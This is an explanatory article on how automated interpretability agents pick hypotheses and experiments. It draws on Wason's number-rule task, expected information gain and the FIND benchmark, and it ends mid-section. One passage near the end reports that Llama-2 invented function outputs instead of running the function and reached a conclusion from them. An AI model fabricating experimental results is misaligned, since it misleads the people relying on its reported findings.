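# How automated interpretability agents choose which hypotheses about model components to test

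## What interpretability agents do and where they have to choose

An automated interpretability agent is a language-model system that studies another neural network. It takes one part of that network, proposes an explanation of what the part does, runs experiments on it, and revises the explanation if the results contradict it. Researchers have mostly done this work by hand, which is slow because a large network has many thousands of parts and explaining even one small mechanism can take several people a long time. An agent is faster, but it usually runs only a handful of experiments on each part, so its final explanation depends a good deal on which explanations it proposed and which of those it tested.

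### The parts of a network

The subject model is the network under study, such as an image classifier that sorts the photographs on a phone, or GPT-2, an early OpenAI text model that predicts the next word. The model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer into an output. The component is the part of the model that an agent tries to explain.

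A neuron is the smallest component. It produces one number for each input (or for each word in the input), which is high for some inputs and close to zero for most. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent that experiments on vision models. One neuron on the project's web page responds to tennis balls.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic and often look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, in effect a weighted combination of many neurons, that represents a concept. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet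 and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature that activates on informal French phrasing.

Modern language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and process them with two main kinds of components. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on the numbers for each token separately. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) collects examples of both from earlier research on GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", three attention heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the last four MLP layers raise the probability of endings above 32 and lower the probability of the rest.

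A circuit is the set of components that together carry out one task. The circuit for the Mary and John sentence has 18 heads in six groups. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use that signal to stop the copying heads from copying "John", so they copy "Mary" instead. Two more heads make "Mary" less likely, and the best available guess is that this guards against overconfident mistakes.

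### The instruments

Exemplars are the inputs from a dataset that activate a component most strongly. MAIA, for instance, can retrieve the 15 images from a large photograph collection that most strongly activate a given neuron. Exemplars are the natural place to start, but they don't show how the component responds to inputs that activate it less strongly.

An attention pattern is the weights that a head places on earlier tokens. If a head places most of its weight on "Mary" at the end of the Mary and John sentence, it is probably fetching that name. The pattern shows where the information comes from but not how the head uses it.

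The logit lens takes an intermediate state from partway through a model, skips the remaining layers, and uses the model's final step to turn that state into next-token probabilities. The calculation is p = softmax(W·LN(h)), where h is the intermediate state, LN is the model's last normalisation and W is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The most probable tokens are a hint about what the component is contributing.

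Those three instruments are observational, but the other two are causal interventions, which change something inside the model and measure the downstream effect. Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero or its average value, so the component no longer carries information about the particular input. If the output hardly changes, the component probably mattered little for that input.

Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, say about the capital of Italy, and replaces a single component's activation with its activation from a similar prompt about Germany. If "Rome" becomes less likely, the component was contributing to that answer, whereas if it becomes more likely, the component was suppressing it. If the probability doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret. As Haklay and colleagues warn in their agent's instructions, the component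 may have no influence, or it may have held the same relevant information in both runs, and only further prompts can distinguish the two.

### From one label to a loop

In one-shot labelling, the simplest way to automate explanation, the labeller has no experiments to choose. In 2023 OpenAI's interpretability team ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 pieces of text, took the 20 that activated a given neuron most, and had GPT-4 write a short explanation from them. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains the procedure clearly. One-shot labelling is still in use. The pipeline in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) passes at most five top examples to a language model in a single call, tells it not to hedge, and gets back one short sentence completing the words "this neuron activates for".

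Rott Shaham's claim in MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* that existing methods "merely label or visualize data in a one-shot process" is slightly unfair to labelling methods, which also check their labels. OpenAI's team had a further model predict a neuron's activations from each explanation, then compared the predictions with the real values. A stricter check puts the predicted activations into the subject model in place of the real ones. The explanation scores 1 if the model's output stays the same, and 0 if the predictions do no better than the neuron's average activation. This check takes a lot of compute, so the team relied mostly on the correlation between predicted and real activations. In the basic procedure, checking happens after the label is written and does not change it.

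The check can also be lenient enough to pass a label that is much too broad. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* scores each label on held-out examples that activate the feature and on random ones that do not. If a feature responds only to dogs, the label "animals" could still score well, because the held-out dogs all fit it and few of the random pictures will contain an animal.

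The French feature's one-shot label described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting, but left out that the text was in colloquial French. The label had some basis, since the later, better explanations also mentioned troubleshooting. When two properties occur together in the exemplars, an agent cannot tell from them which one the feature responds to. Someone has to find or write text with only one of the properties.

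An agent can write that text, which is the main argument for the loop of observing, proposing, testing and revising. If the exemplars for the tennis-ball neuron all show balls on grass courts, an agent might propose three hypotheses: tennis balls, round yellow-green objects, and sport on grass. It then generates images of a tennis ball on a kitchen table, a yellow-green balloon and a football match, and records the activations. If only the ball on the table produces a strong response, the result counts against the other two hypotheses. Another picture of a ball on a grass court would have been nearly useless for telling the hypotheses apart, because all three predict a response to it.

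The loop does not guarantee a better explanation. On six circuit-analysis tasks from published work, Haklay and colleagues found that their agent's explanations agreed with the human ones about as well as a one-shot labeller's did.

### Five choices

Every pass through such an investigation involves some or all of these choices:

1. which component to study;
2. which candidate hypotheses to state;
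3. which of them to test first;
4. which experiment to run;
5. when to stop.

People or fixed code usually choose which component the agent studies. Rott Shaham and colleagues drew 100 neurons at random from each of three vision models. Haklay and colleagues took their circuits from earlier papers and ran the agent on every component separately. Keeping this choice from the agent makes sense when the aim is to measure how well it explains things, because an agent that picked its own neurons could score well by picking easy ones.

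Marin-Llobet and Ferrando go further towards automating the search. A user can ask the system in plain words to find features related to Spanish, for example. Most of the selection is still statistical. Code compares each feature's activations on one group of prompts with its activations on the others, discards differences that are weak or likely due to chance, and ranks the rest. A language model then screens these candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4% of them.

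The language model proposes the candidate hypotheses, within limits the designers set. Rott Shaham and colleagues instruct MAIA to write several, some general and some very specific. Haklay and colleagues report that their agent states three to five in each round, although the prompt allows two to five. HyVE, the agent in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), proposes one at a time. Its designers withhold their list of standard component roles at this stage so that the model does not just choose from the list. They also add each refuted claim to the input for the next attempt.

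The language model also designs most of the experiments, but the agents' designers impose different kinds of rules on it. Haklay and colleagues require activation patching, arguing that observation alone cannot establish what a component does. HyVE must write a plan before it writes any code, and the plan must include the result that would count against the hypothesis. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando require each hypothesis to be tested on twelve texts that should activate the feature and twelve matched texts that should not, but let the model choose the texts.

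Rules for when to stop testing a component range from the agent's own judgement to numerical criteria. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built stops when it considers its hypothesis proved, which took an average of 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls per component. HyVE moves on to the next component once a test supports the current hypothesis. *AnyBottle* (2026), which uses a version of MAIA to label visual concepts, lets the agent finish when it is confident but prompts it to conclude after 25 rounds even if it is not. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando set a maximum number of rounds, such as five. Their code can end the loop sooner if the leading hypothesis has stayed the same, its average rank has improved by less than half a place, and new control texts have produced no further counterexamples.

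### Where the order comes from

Most of these agents don't use probabilities to decide which hypothesis to test first. A statistician building the loop from scratch might give each hypothesis a probability, calculate which experiment should shift those probabilities most, run it and update. The published prompts for MAIA and for the circuit agent of Haklay and colleagues contain no probabilities and no rule for ranking hypotheses. MAIA is told to test all of its hypotheses. Haklay and colleagues tell their agent to design experiments that will show which hypothesis is most plausible, but they don't specify an order. Both formats number the hypotheses, but only in the order the model wrote them. HyVE tests the one hypothesis that the model writes, so it hardly needs a way to choose.

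Marin-Llobet and Ferrando are the exception. Their code scores every hypothesis on seven metrics, ranks the candidates on each metric, and averages the ranks. The agent then revises a hypothesis based on where it did worst, so the formula influences the next hypothesis. But the formula can only rank hypotheses that the agent has already written down and tested.

The order in which an agent tests hypotheses comes from the text the model generates, so anything that influences that text also influences the order. The most obvious influence is the prompt. Haklay and colleagues repeatedly tell their agent to distinguish information about a token's position from information about its meaning, so it will probably propose hypotheses about position and meaning. That may well be sound advice for attention heads, but it still reflects what the researchers expect the answer to look like.

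Starting evidence has a similar effect. The same agent begins with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten prompts from one task. On those prompts, a head that does something quite general will look specialized for that task. The agent's instructions therefore call for trying new sentences as well, but it has no tool for searching ordinary text and has to invent them. It will not find out how the head behaves on kinds of sentences it does not think of.

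Stopping rules determine how far down its list of hypotheses an agent gets. HyVE ends an investigation once one hypothesis is supported, so it may never propose a rival that would have passed the same test. An agent that stops when it is confident may stop on little evidence if it becomes confident easily, even when instructed to be thorough. MAIA's prompt calls for proof in multiple experiments, yet Rott Shaham and colleagues found that the agent sometimes settled on a description after generating a single image with a high activation.

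## The number-rule task: how people and language models test a guess

Decades before anyone built an interpretability agent, psychologists were studying people who settle on an explanation too early. The classic experiment is in Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). It is simple enough to show exactly why some tests are useless, and researchers have recently given versions of it to language models.

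### Wason's experiment

Wason gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that these fitted a simple rule he had in mind. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers (triples), with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each triple fitted. He told them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If the rule was wrong, he said so and they carried on until they found the right one, gave up or ran past 45 minutes.

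The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Of the 29 students, six announced the correct rule on their first try, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced a rule. Nearly all the wrong rules were too narrow, and the most common was that the numbers go up in twos. By the end of the session, 21 students had found the rule.

Wason also checked each triple against the reasons the student had written down so far. The ratio of triples that conflicted with a reason to triples that agreed with one averaged 1.79 among students who were right first time and 0.24 among those who were wrong. Of the 22 who were wrong, 15 had tried no conflicting triples. The students who were wrong had also stopped sooner, after an average of 3.7 triples compared with 8 for those who were right. It's hard to separate the two habits, since someone who stops after three or four triples has had little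 chance to try a conflicting one.

One 19-year-old student thought the rule was adding two. She tried 1-3-5, 16-18-20 and 99-101-103, then announced her rule. When Wason told her it was wrong, she proposed that the middle number is the mean of the other two. That was also wrong. After a few more triples, she proposed that the third number equals the second plus the difference between the first two, which is her second rule in different words. She gave up after 45 minutes.

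The student didn't need a better guess to discover that hers was wrong. As Wason points out, a student who thinks the rule is adding two only has to test a triple that looks like the earlier ones but breaks that guess, such as 2-4-7. If the triple fits Wason's rule, the guess is wrong. A triple like 6-4-2 also breaks the guess, but Wason would answer no, as the student would expect, so it wouldn't reveal the mistake.

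### When positive tests work

Wason took his results as evidence that intelligent people rarely try to refute their own beliefs. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that the students' habit was reasonable but happened to fail on this task. A positive test is a case where the guess predicts a yes, and a negative test is a case where it predicts a no. For the guess "goes up by two", 6-8-10 is a positive test and 2-4-7 is a negative one.

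If a student's guess is narrower than the true rule, only a negative test can expose the mistake. Every triple that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so a positive test will always get a yes.

If the guess is too wide, only positive tests can refute it. Suppose the true rule were consecutive even numbers. The positive test 1-3-5 would get a no and refute "goes up by two", but negative tests couldn't, because any triple that doesn't go up by two also breaks the true rule. If the true rule were three even numbers in any order, the guess and the rule would partly overlap, and either type of test could refute the guess, since 1-3-5 would get an unexpected no and 4-6-2 an unexpected yes.

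People usually don't know which of these situations they are in, but Klayman and Ha show that a positive test is often more likely than a negative one to refute a wrong guess. Suppose the guess and the true rule each cover about the same share p of all cases. The guess then wrongly includes about as many cases as it wrongly leaves out, and each group is a share m of all cases. A positive test picks a case inside the guess, so it finds a mistake with probability m/p. A negative test picks a case outside the guess and finds one with probability m/(1 − p). The positive test is therefore (1 − p)/p times as likely to refute the guess, or 99 times as likely if the guess is about who has a disease that affects 1% of people.

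The argument depends on the guess covering about as many triples as the true rule. In Wason's task, about one triple in six is in increasing order, but only a tiny fraction go up by exactly two, so the students' guesses were far too narrow and the advantage disappeared. Trying to prove a guess wrong is also a different policy from testing cases that the guess excludes. The two coincide in Wason's task only because he designed it that way. A run of positive tests is therefore weak evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour a hypothesis one already holds.

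A later version of the task supports this reading. Klayman and Ha describe an experiment by Tweney and colleagues in which the experimenter called increasing triples DAX and all others MED, instead of answering yes or no. People did much better, although they used even fewer negative tests. They treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and ran positive tests of both, so they tried triples that their first guess did not cover without trying to refute it.

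Most components respond strongly to only a small share of inputs, so positive tests are a sensible default for an interpretability agent too, provided its label is about as broad as the component's actual behaviour. Positive tests won't reveal that a label is too specific, which is a known fault of some of MAIA's descriptions. A label that overlooks an exception is too broad, and a positive test will reveal this only if the tested input happens to be the exception.

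### How much a test can be expected to reveal

A more general way to judge a test is to ask how much its answer should reduce uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Entropy measures that uncertainty in bits. If the hypotheses have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is 0 when one hypothesis is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. The expected information gain of a test x is the entropy of the beliefs before the test minus the expected entropy after it:

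EIG(x) = H(before) − Σ P(answer | x) · H(after that answer)

The sum runs over the possible answers because the actual gain depends on the answer, which is unknown when the question is chosen (*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, 2025).

Suppose, for illustration, that a student in Wason's task gives "rises by two" a probability of 0.5, "rising even numbers" 0.3 and "any rising numbers" 0.2. The table shows the answer each rule predicts for five triples.

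| Triple | Rises by two (0.5) | Rising even numbers (0.3) | Any rising numbers (0.2) | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | yes | yes | yes | 0 bits |
| 6-4-2 | no | no | no | 0 bits |
| 1-3-5 | yes | no | yes | 0.88 bits |
| 2-4-8 | no | yes | yes | 1 bit |
| 1-2-5 | no | no | yes | 0.72 bits |

The starting entropy is 1.49 bits. All three rules agree about 8-10-12 and about 6-4-2, so neither answer can change anything.

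The triple 1-3-5 gets a yes with probability 0.7. A yes would rule out "rising even numbers" and leave the other two rules at about 0.71 and 0.29, with an entropy of 0.86 bits. A no would leave only "rising even numbers", so the entropy would be 0. The expected entropy after the test is 0.7 × 0.86 = 0.60 bits, so the gain is 0.88 bits.

The triple 2-4-8 does slightly better because a yes and a no are equally likely. A no would leave only "rises by two", while a yes would leave the other two rules with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and an entropy of 0.97 bits. The expected entropy after the test is 0.49 bits, and the information gain is 1 bit.

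Although 1-3-5 is a positive test of the leading guess, it is informative because it separates that guess from a rival. It is even a better test than 1-2-5, which fits neither of the two more popular guesses and will probably get the "no" that both predict. A student told only to look for counterexamples to "rises by two" would not test 1-3-5 and might well pick 1-2-5, or 6-4-2, which would provide no information.

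The formula can pick a diagnostic test, one whose result depends on which of the listed rules is true, but it doesn't account for rules that aren't on the list. If the true rule were "any three different numbers", 6-4-2 would be the only triple in the table that could reveal it, because the answer would be yes and all three listed rules predict no. The formula gives that triple a value of zero.

### Language models on rule discovery

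Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a version of Wason's task to eleven language models, counting models with a switchable thinking mode once for each setting. In thinking mode, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each game started with a triple that fitted four rules, including the hidden one. For example, the numbers −9, 55, −71 are all odd, have the largest in the middle, mix positive and negative, and include a multiple of three. The model alternated between guessing the rule and testing a triple for up to 45 turns, and succeeded if any guess was right.

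Success rates over 80 games ranged from 6% for a small Qwen3 model without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The nearest human figure is from Wason's study, where 21 of 29 students (72%) eventually found the rule, but the rules were different, so the results are hard to compare. Between 12% and 42% of the models' tests conflicted with their current guess, and models that ran more of these tests tended to find more rules.

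That correlation doesn't explain everything. Switching on thinking mode raised the largest Qwen3 model's success rate from 33% to 41%, but the share of its tests that conflicted with its guess fell from a third to about an eighth. Thinking must have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses. The measure also counts every positive test as confirmatory, including tests like 1-3-5 that separate the guess from a rival. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's point but keep Wason's measure because the hidden rules in their study are generally broad.

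They then tried two prompts borrowed from research on people. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick a property of its last triple and build a new triple with the opposite property. The DAX and MED prompt asks the model to guess both rules. The paper's main result is that such prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, but those figures match the averages for the six thinking models only. The five non-thinking models averaged 19% without either prompt, 25% with Think-in-Opposites and 13% with DAX and MED. So both prompts help models that reason at length before choosing a test, but DAX and MED seems to lower the success of models that don't.

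Training also improved success rates. Jhaveri and colleagues recorded the tests that a model chose under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, trained Qwen3 models to imitate them, and then removed the prompt. The best result came from training a small model on a larger model's tests, which almost tripled the small model's success rate. Some of the benefit carried over to the Blicket test, where a player works out which objects switch on a machine and by what rule. Models trained on their own number-game tests did better on the Blicket test than their untrained versions, though using the prompt directly worked better still.

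*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with words, partly because language models have very likely read about the 2-4-6 task in training. A model might see "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis" and have to discover that the rule is "animals". The examples come from a narrower category, here vertebrates, so the obvious first guess is too narrow, as in Wason's task. Each of twelve models played 100 games of up to 20 turns and stated the hypothesis behind each test.

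GPT-5.2-Chat solved the most games, 75%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. The best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, solved 41%, and GPT-5-Nano solved only 12%. Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% of the tests by models without extended reasoning. In a regression over all 1,200 games, going from no positive tests to only positive tests multiplied the odds of success by 0.016.

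This relationship is strong because of how the game is set up. Bertolazzi and colleagues had a language model label how each hypothesis related to the true rule, and for almost every model tested, the hypothesis was too narrow in more than half of the turns. On a benchmark where first guesses were usually too wide, the same preference for negative tests would presumably look like a weakness. A better measure is how often a test refuted the current hypothesis, given how that hypothesis related to the rule. This happened in 18% of tests for Llama-4-Maverick and 59% for GPT-OSS-20B.

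Poor hypotheses also contributed to failures. In failed games, the models more often held hypotheses that only partly overlapped the true rule, and some guesses were about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one such guess in 92% of the games it lost. Lost games always run the full 20 turns, which leaves more time for odd guesses, so some of these guesses may be a result of being stuck rather than the cause. But if a model lists only guesses about spelling, it can't reach "animals" by choosing better tests until it writes a different list.

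### Choosing tests by a formula

In both studies, the models chose their tests by writing text, as most interpretability agents do. Some researchers calculate how useful an experiment would be, either to grade a model's choices or to choose experiments for it.

*BoxingGym* (2025) uses the calculation to grade language models, which choose experiments on simulated systems, such as a growing population, and then predict how the systems will behave. For each system, the benchmark compares the expected information gain of the model's experiments with the highest gain among 100 random ones. The shortfall is the model's regret. Unlike a success rate, regret distinguishes choosing uninformative experiments from drawing the wrong conclusion from informative ones. After ten experiments, models often predicted better if they had started with no prior information about the system.

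An agent that chooses experiments by expected information gain needs well-calibrated probabilities, and language models do not reliably produce them. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested this on biological hypotheses, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a cancer cell line. The model read up to 16 results from related experiments and stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. Half of the hypotheses were true, so a forecaster who always answers 50% has an average squared error of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both far more recent than the models in the rule-discovery studies, did not do significantly better. They tended to rank true hypotheses above false ones, but their stated probabilities were systematically too low.

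Igoe and colleagues trained an open model, Ibis0, with a reward for accurate probabilities. They then used its probabilities to calculate expected information gain and chose experiments on that basis. This yielded about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as prompting the best frontier model to choose. The comparison changes both the probabilities and the method of choosing, so it doesn't show how well selecting by expected information gain would work with an untrained model's probabilities. The training also might not help an interpretability agent. When the team trained a version on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its probabilities stayed well scaled, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

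Another option is to train the model to choose informative questions without running the calculation at every step. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, rewarded models for the information they gained in Twenty Questions. The trained models beat methods that do the calculation during the game, with much less computation, and also improved on a benchmark of clinical conversations.

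The results in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) are more mixed. Training raised a small Qwen2.5 model's success rate on animals from 8% to 21%, but a larger model's only from 35% to 39%. On plants, BED-LLM, which designs its experiments while the model is running, did better than training for both models. But on animals it cut the larger model's success rate from 35% to 26%, so an explicit method for choosing questions can do worse than the model's own judgement.

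*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) ranks lines of enquiry by surprise, meaning how far a result shifts a language model's belief in a hypothesis. The system receives a dataset with no research question, and the model proposes hypotheses and writes code to test them. The system repeatedly prompts the model to judge whether a hypothesis is true, before and after the model is given the result. It uses the counts of these answers to build a probability distribution for the model's belief at each stage, then calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, D(after ‖ before). The divergence is treated as surprise only if the average belief has crossed 50%.

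This condition is fairly demanding because the "after" distribution keeps the earlier answers. Suppose the model answers "true" 8 times out of 10 before the test, which gives an average belief of (1 + 8)/(2 + 10) = 0.75. If it answers "true" 3 times out of 10 afterwards, the average falls to (1 + 8 + 3)/(2 + 20) = 0.55, and the result does not count as a surprise. It would count if the model answered "true" only once, which would lower the average to 0.45.

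The system can't know a hypothesis's surprise before testing it, so it uses past surprises as a guide. It arranges hypotheses in a tree, with each new one growing out of earlier results, and gives every branch the score

S/N + C·√(2 log N_parent / N)

where S is the number of surprises in the branch, N is the number of visits to it, N_parent is the number of visits to the branch above it, and C is a constant. The first term favours branches that have produced surprises and the second favours branches that the search has neglected.

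With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, this search found between 5% and 29% more surprises than other search methods using the same model, GPT-4o. The human check is stronger evidence, because the search was optimising the same quantity that Agarwal and colleagues then counted. Experts were also surprised by about two-thirds of the results that counted as surprising for the model. The remaining third were presumably often new to the model but already known to the experts. The formula selects which branch to extend, but the language model still writes each new hypothesis as free text, based on the experiments and results already in that branch.

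## The FIND benchmark: agents that start from common words

Wason could tell students when their guess was wrong because he had made up the rule himself. Nobody knows the right answer for a real neuron in advance, so it is hard to check an agent's explanation of one. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *FIND* (Function Interpretation and Description) by writing 2,275 small functions that behave like parts of a neural network and having language models work out what each one does. The paper also introduced the automated interpretability agent (AIA), a forerunner of the same group's MAIA.

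The agent can't see a function's code. It chooses inputs, runs the function, reads the outputs, and repeats this until it is ready to describe the function. Such a description leaves out the internal mechanism, but the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that it can still be valuable if it helps people predict what a model will do with new inputs.

### Four types of function

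The 1,000 numeric functions take a number and return a number. Most are a single formula, such as a straight line or a sine wave, and 15% add or multiply two formulas. The 1,000 string functions change a piece of text, for example by reversing it or replacing one letter with another, and 70% make two changes in a row.

The 200 entity functions imitate neurons that respond to a concept, such as road transport, chess or Greek mythology. Sixty of them respond to either of two concepts, as a polysemantic neuron might. Each function passes the agent's word to Vicuna-13B, an open language model, with an instruction to answer 1 if the word is related to the concept and 0 if it isn't. The output is

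s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. Words that people had listed as related to a concept scored 0.85 on average, and words from other concepts scored 0.08.

The 75 relation functions return a fact about the input, such as the capital of a country or the colour of a gemstone. Each of the 25 basic relations also comes in two versions with an exception. One version of the capitals function returns "undefined" for countries in Asia, and another does so for countries in South America. Some numeric functions also have exceptions, where random values close to the function's average replace the correct ones on part of the range. These corrupted subdomains imitate a real model that behaves oddly on some inputs, perhaps because of bias in its training data.

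### How FIND scores a description

The agent writes code to reproduce each numeric function. If f is the true function and g is the agent's version, the code passes when E[(f − g)²] / E[f²] is below 0.1 over inputs from −128 to 128. Code for a string function must give exactly the right output on test inputs.

For string, entity and relation functions, FIND also scores the agent's written description with a multiple-choice test. A version of Vicuna trained as an evaluator reads the description and three examples, only one of which comes from the function, and picks the example that fits best. It does this ten times per function. When people took the same test, their scores for each function correlated with the evaluator's at about 0.9.

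A useless description would score about a third by chance, so a score of 0.56 does not mean that the agent explained 56% of the functions. If the evaluator can answer a share k of the questions from the description and guesses on the rest, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/3. A score of 0.56 then means that k is 0.34, and a score of 0.89 means that k is about 0.84.

### The road-transport dialogue

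Schwettmann and colleagues published a full dialogue in which a GPT-4 agent investigated the function for road transport. The agent tried 25 words in four rounds.

| Round | Words that got a response | Words that scored close to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | car 0.98 | cat 0.0006, dog 0.0013, fish 0.0003, tree 0.0013, house 0.0007 |
| 2 | bicycle 0.41 | airplane 0.0014, love, hate, happiness, sadness |
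| 3 | bus 0.98, train 0.13 | boat 0.0004, walking, running, swimming, lion, television |
| 4 | motorcycle 0.95, scooter 0.54 | helicopter 0.0011, submarine 0.0012, spaceship |

The agent was lucky to include "car" in its first six words. After the second round it suggested that the function responds to transport, although "airplane" had already scored almost nothing. "Boat" also scored low in the third round, and the agent narrowed its hypothesis to ground transportation, specifically vehicles. "Airplane" and "boat" were diagnostic tests because they should score high if the function responds to transport in general, but low if it responds only to transport on land.

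"Train" was also informative, because it was almost the only one of the 25 words that could distinguish a function for ground transport from one for road transport. A ground transport function should have scored "train" about as high as "bus", but "train" scored 0.13, far above the unrelated words and far below "bus". The agent didn't follow this up.

The agent spent the last round on words that couldn't distinguish the ground transport hypothesis from the road transport hypothesis. Both predict high scores for "motorcycle" and "scooter", and low scores for "helicopter", "submarine" and "spaceship", so the round had an expected information gain of zero for choosing between them. Rail vehicles such as "tram" or "locomotive" would have been much better choices.

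The agent's final label was ground transportation vehicles, which is too wide because it includes trains. It is probably also too narrow, because it covers only vehicles. The function uses Vicuna to check whether a word is related to road transport, so "motorway" and "traffic light" would presumably score well too, but the agent didn't test any words like these. The final description also lists "scooter" alongside "car" and "bus" without mentioning its middling score.

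FIND's multiple-choice test would rarely detect the mistake about trains. The evaluator has to choose between a word about road transport and two words from other functions. If those two are drawn evenly from the other 139 single concepts, one will come from FIND's separate rail transport function in only about one question in 70. In the other questions, "ground transportation" helps the evaluator choose the right answer about as well as "road transport" does. The two labels are also easy to confuse. *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, an MIT CSAIL news article about the project, swaps them and gives ground transportation as the true answer.

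### Common words and narrow concepts

An agent that started with the same six words would have learned nothing about most of FIND's concepts. Schwettmann and colleagues found that the agents tended to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't activate a function for the New York Times or for arachnids. They did this even though the prompt encouraged a diverse and random selection of words, both common and obscure, concrete and abstract.

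Suppose a function responds to 1% of words. An agent that tries 25 words at random has a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of getting no response at all. Common words aren't a random sample, since they come from the same few categories each time: animals, food, household objects, feelings. An agent could test them for a long time without reaching spiders or newspapers. In practice the agents stopped much sooner, and GPT-4 averaged only 4.1 rounds of testing per function.

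Wason gave his students a first example that fitted the rule, but the FIND agent has to discover its own. Until it does, it has no response to work from and can't make much use of the careful testing that the earlier number-rule experiments call for.

### Starting from exemplars

Schwettmann and colleagues therefore tried giving the models a better start on the entity and relation functions. They took ten inputs for each function from human-written lists, two related to the function and eight unrelated. These inputs serve the same purpose as the exemplars for a real neuron.

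In one condition, the model saw the outputs for the ten inputs and wrote a description without running any tests, as in one-shot labelling. In the other, an agent started from the ten inputs and then ran its own experiments. The table compares both with the agent working alone.

| Function type and model | Agent alone | Fixed exemplars | Exemplars plus agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities, GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
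| Entities, GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Entities, Llama-2-70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Relations, GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Relations, GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Relations, Llama-2-70B | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

On entities, all of GPT-4's improvement came from the ten words and none from its own experiments. There was still room to improve, because the evaluator scores 0.98 when it is given the true description. GPT-3.5 almost matched GPT-4 once both had the exemplars and could run tests. If poor reasoning had been the main problem, a better start shouldn't have nearly closed the gap between them. Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that narrow search limited the agents.

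That is probably right for entities, but providing exemplars is closer to giving the agent part of the answer than to broadening its search. The people who wrote the lists knew the concept, so two of the ten words are guaranteed to be related to it. A stricter test would give the agent a few hundred words from many subjects, with no guarantee that any of them is relevant. With a real neuron, though, an agent such as MAIA can get exemplars without anyone knowing the answer.

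On relations, GPT-4's own experiments made a bigger difference. The agent alone and the fixed exemplars scored within 0.04 of each other, a gap too small to mean much with 75 functions, but the combination reached 0.92. One likely reason is that two correct examples of a relation often fit more than one rule. One of FIND's functions takes an opera and returns its language. Suppose the examples are *La traviata*, which returns Italian, and *Carmen*, which returns French. The function might return the language of the opera or the nationality of its composer. Testing *The Marriage of Figaro* would distinguish the two rules, since Mozart was Austrian and the text is Italian.

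Choosing that opera takes some thought, and the weaker models gained less from being able to run experiments. Adding experiments to the exemplars raised GPT-4's score on relations by 0.18, GPT-3.5's by 0.04 and Llama-2-70B's by 0.02. So a good start matters most when an agent struggles to get any response. Once several explanations fit the responses, good reasoning matters more.

Llama-2's low scores have a simpler explanation. It often made up the outputs instead of running the function. When asked about a function for journalism, the 13B version invented scores for "dog", "tree", "car" and "house" and concluded that the function responds to physical objects.

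### When the search is good and the reasoning isn't

The other dialogue in the paper shows GPT-4 searching thoroughly and then misreading what it found. The function was

f(x) = −4.5 · tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7)) + 5.2

which stays near 9.7 for low values of x, drops steeply around x = 5.7 and then stays near 0.7. The agent tried a few widely spaced numbers, saw that the value changed somewhere between −50 and 50, and tested every whole number in that range. This was a sensible plan, and the results located the drop precisely: f(5) was 8.05, f(6) was 3.81 and f(7) was 1.23.

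The agent then reported that the drop happens between −6 and 0. Its own results contradicted this, since f(0) was still 9.7. It also reported some noise, though the function has none. The agent needed to check its description against the existing data rather than collect more.

### Missed exceptions and the 48% figure

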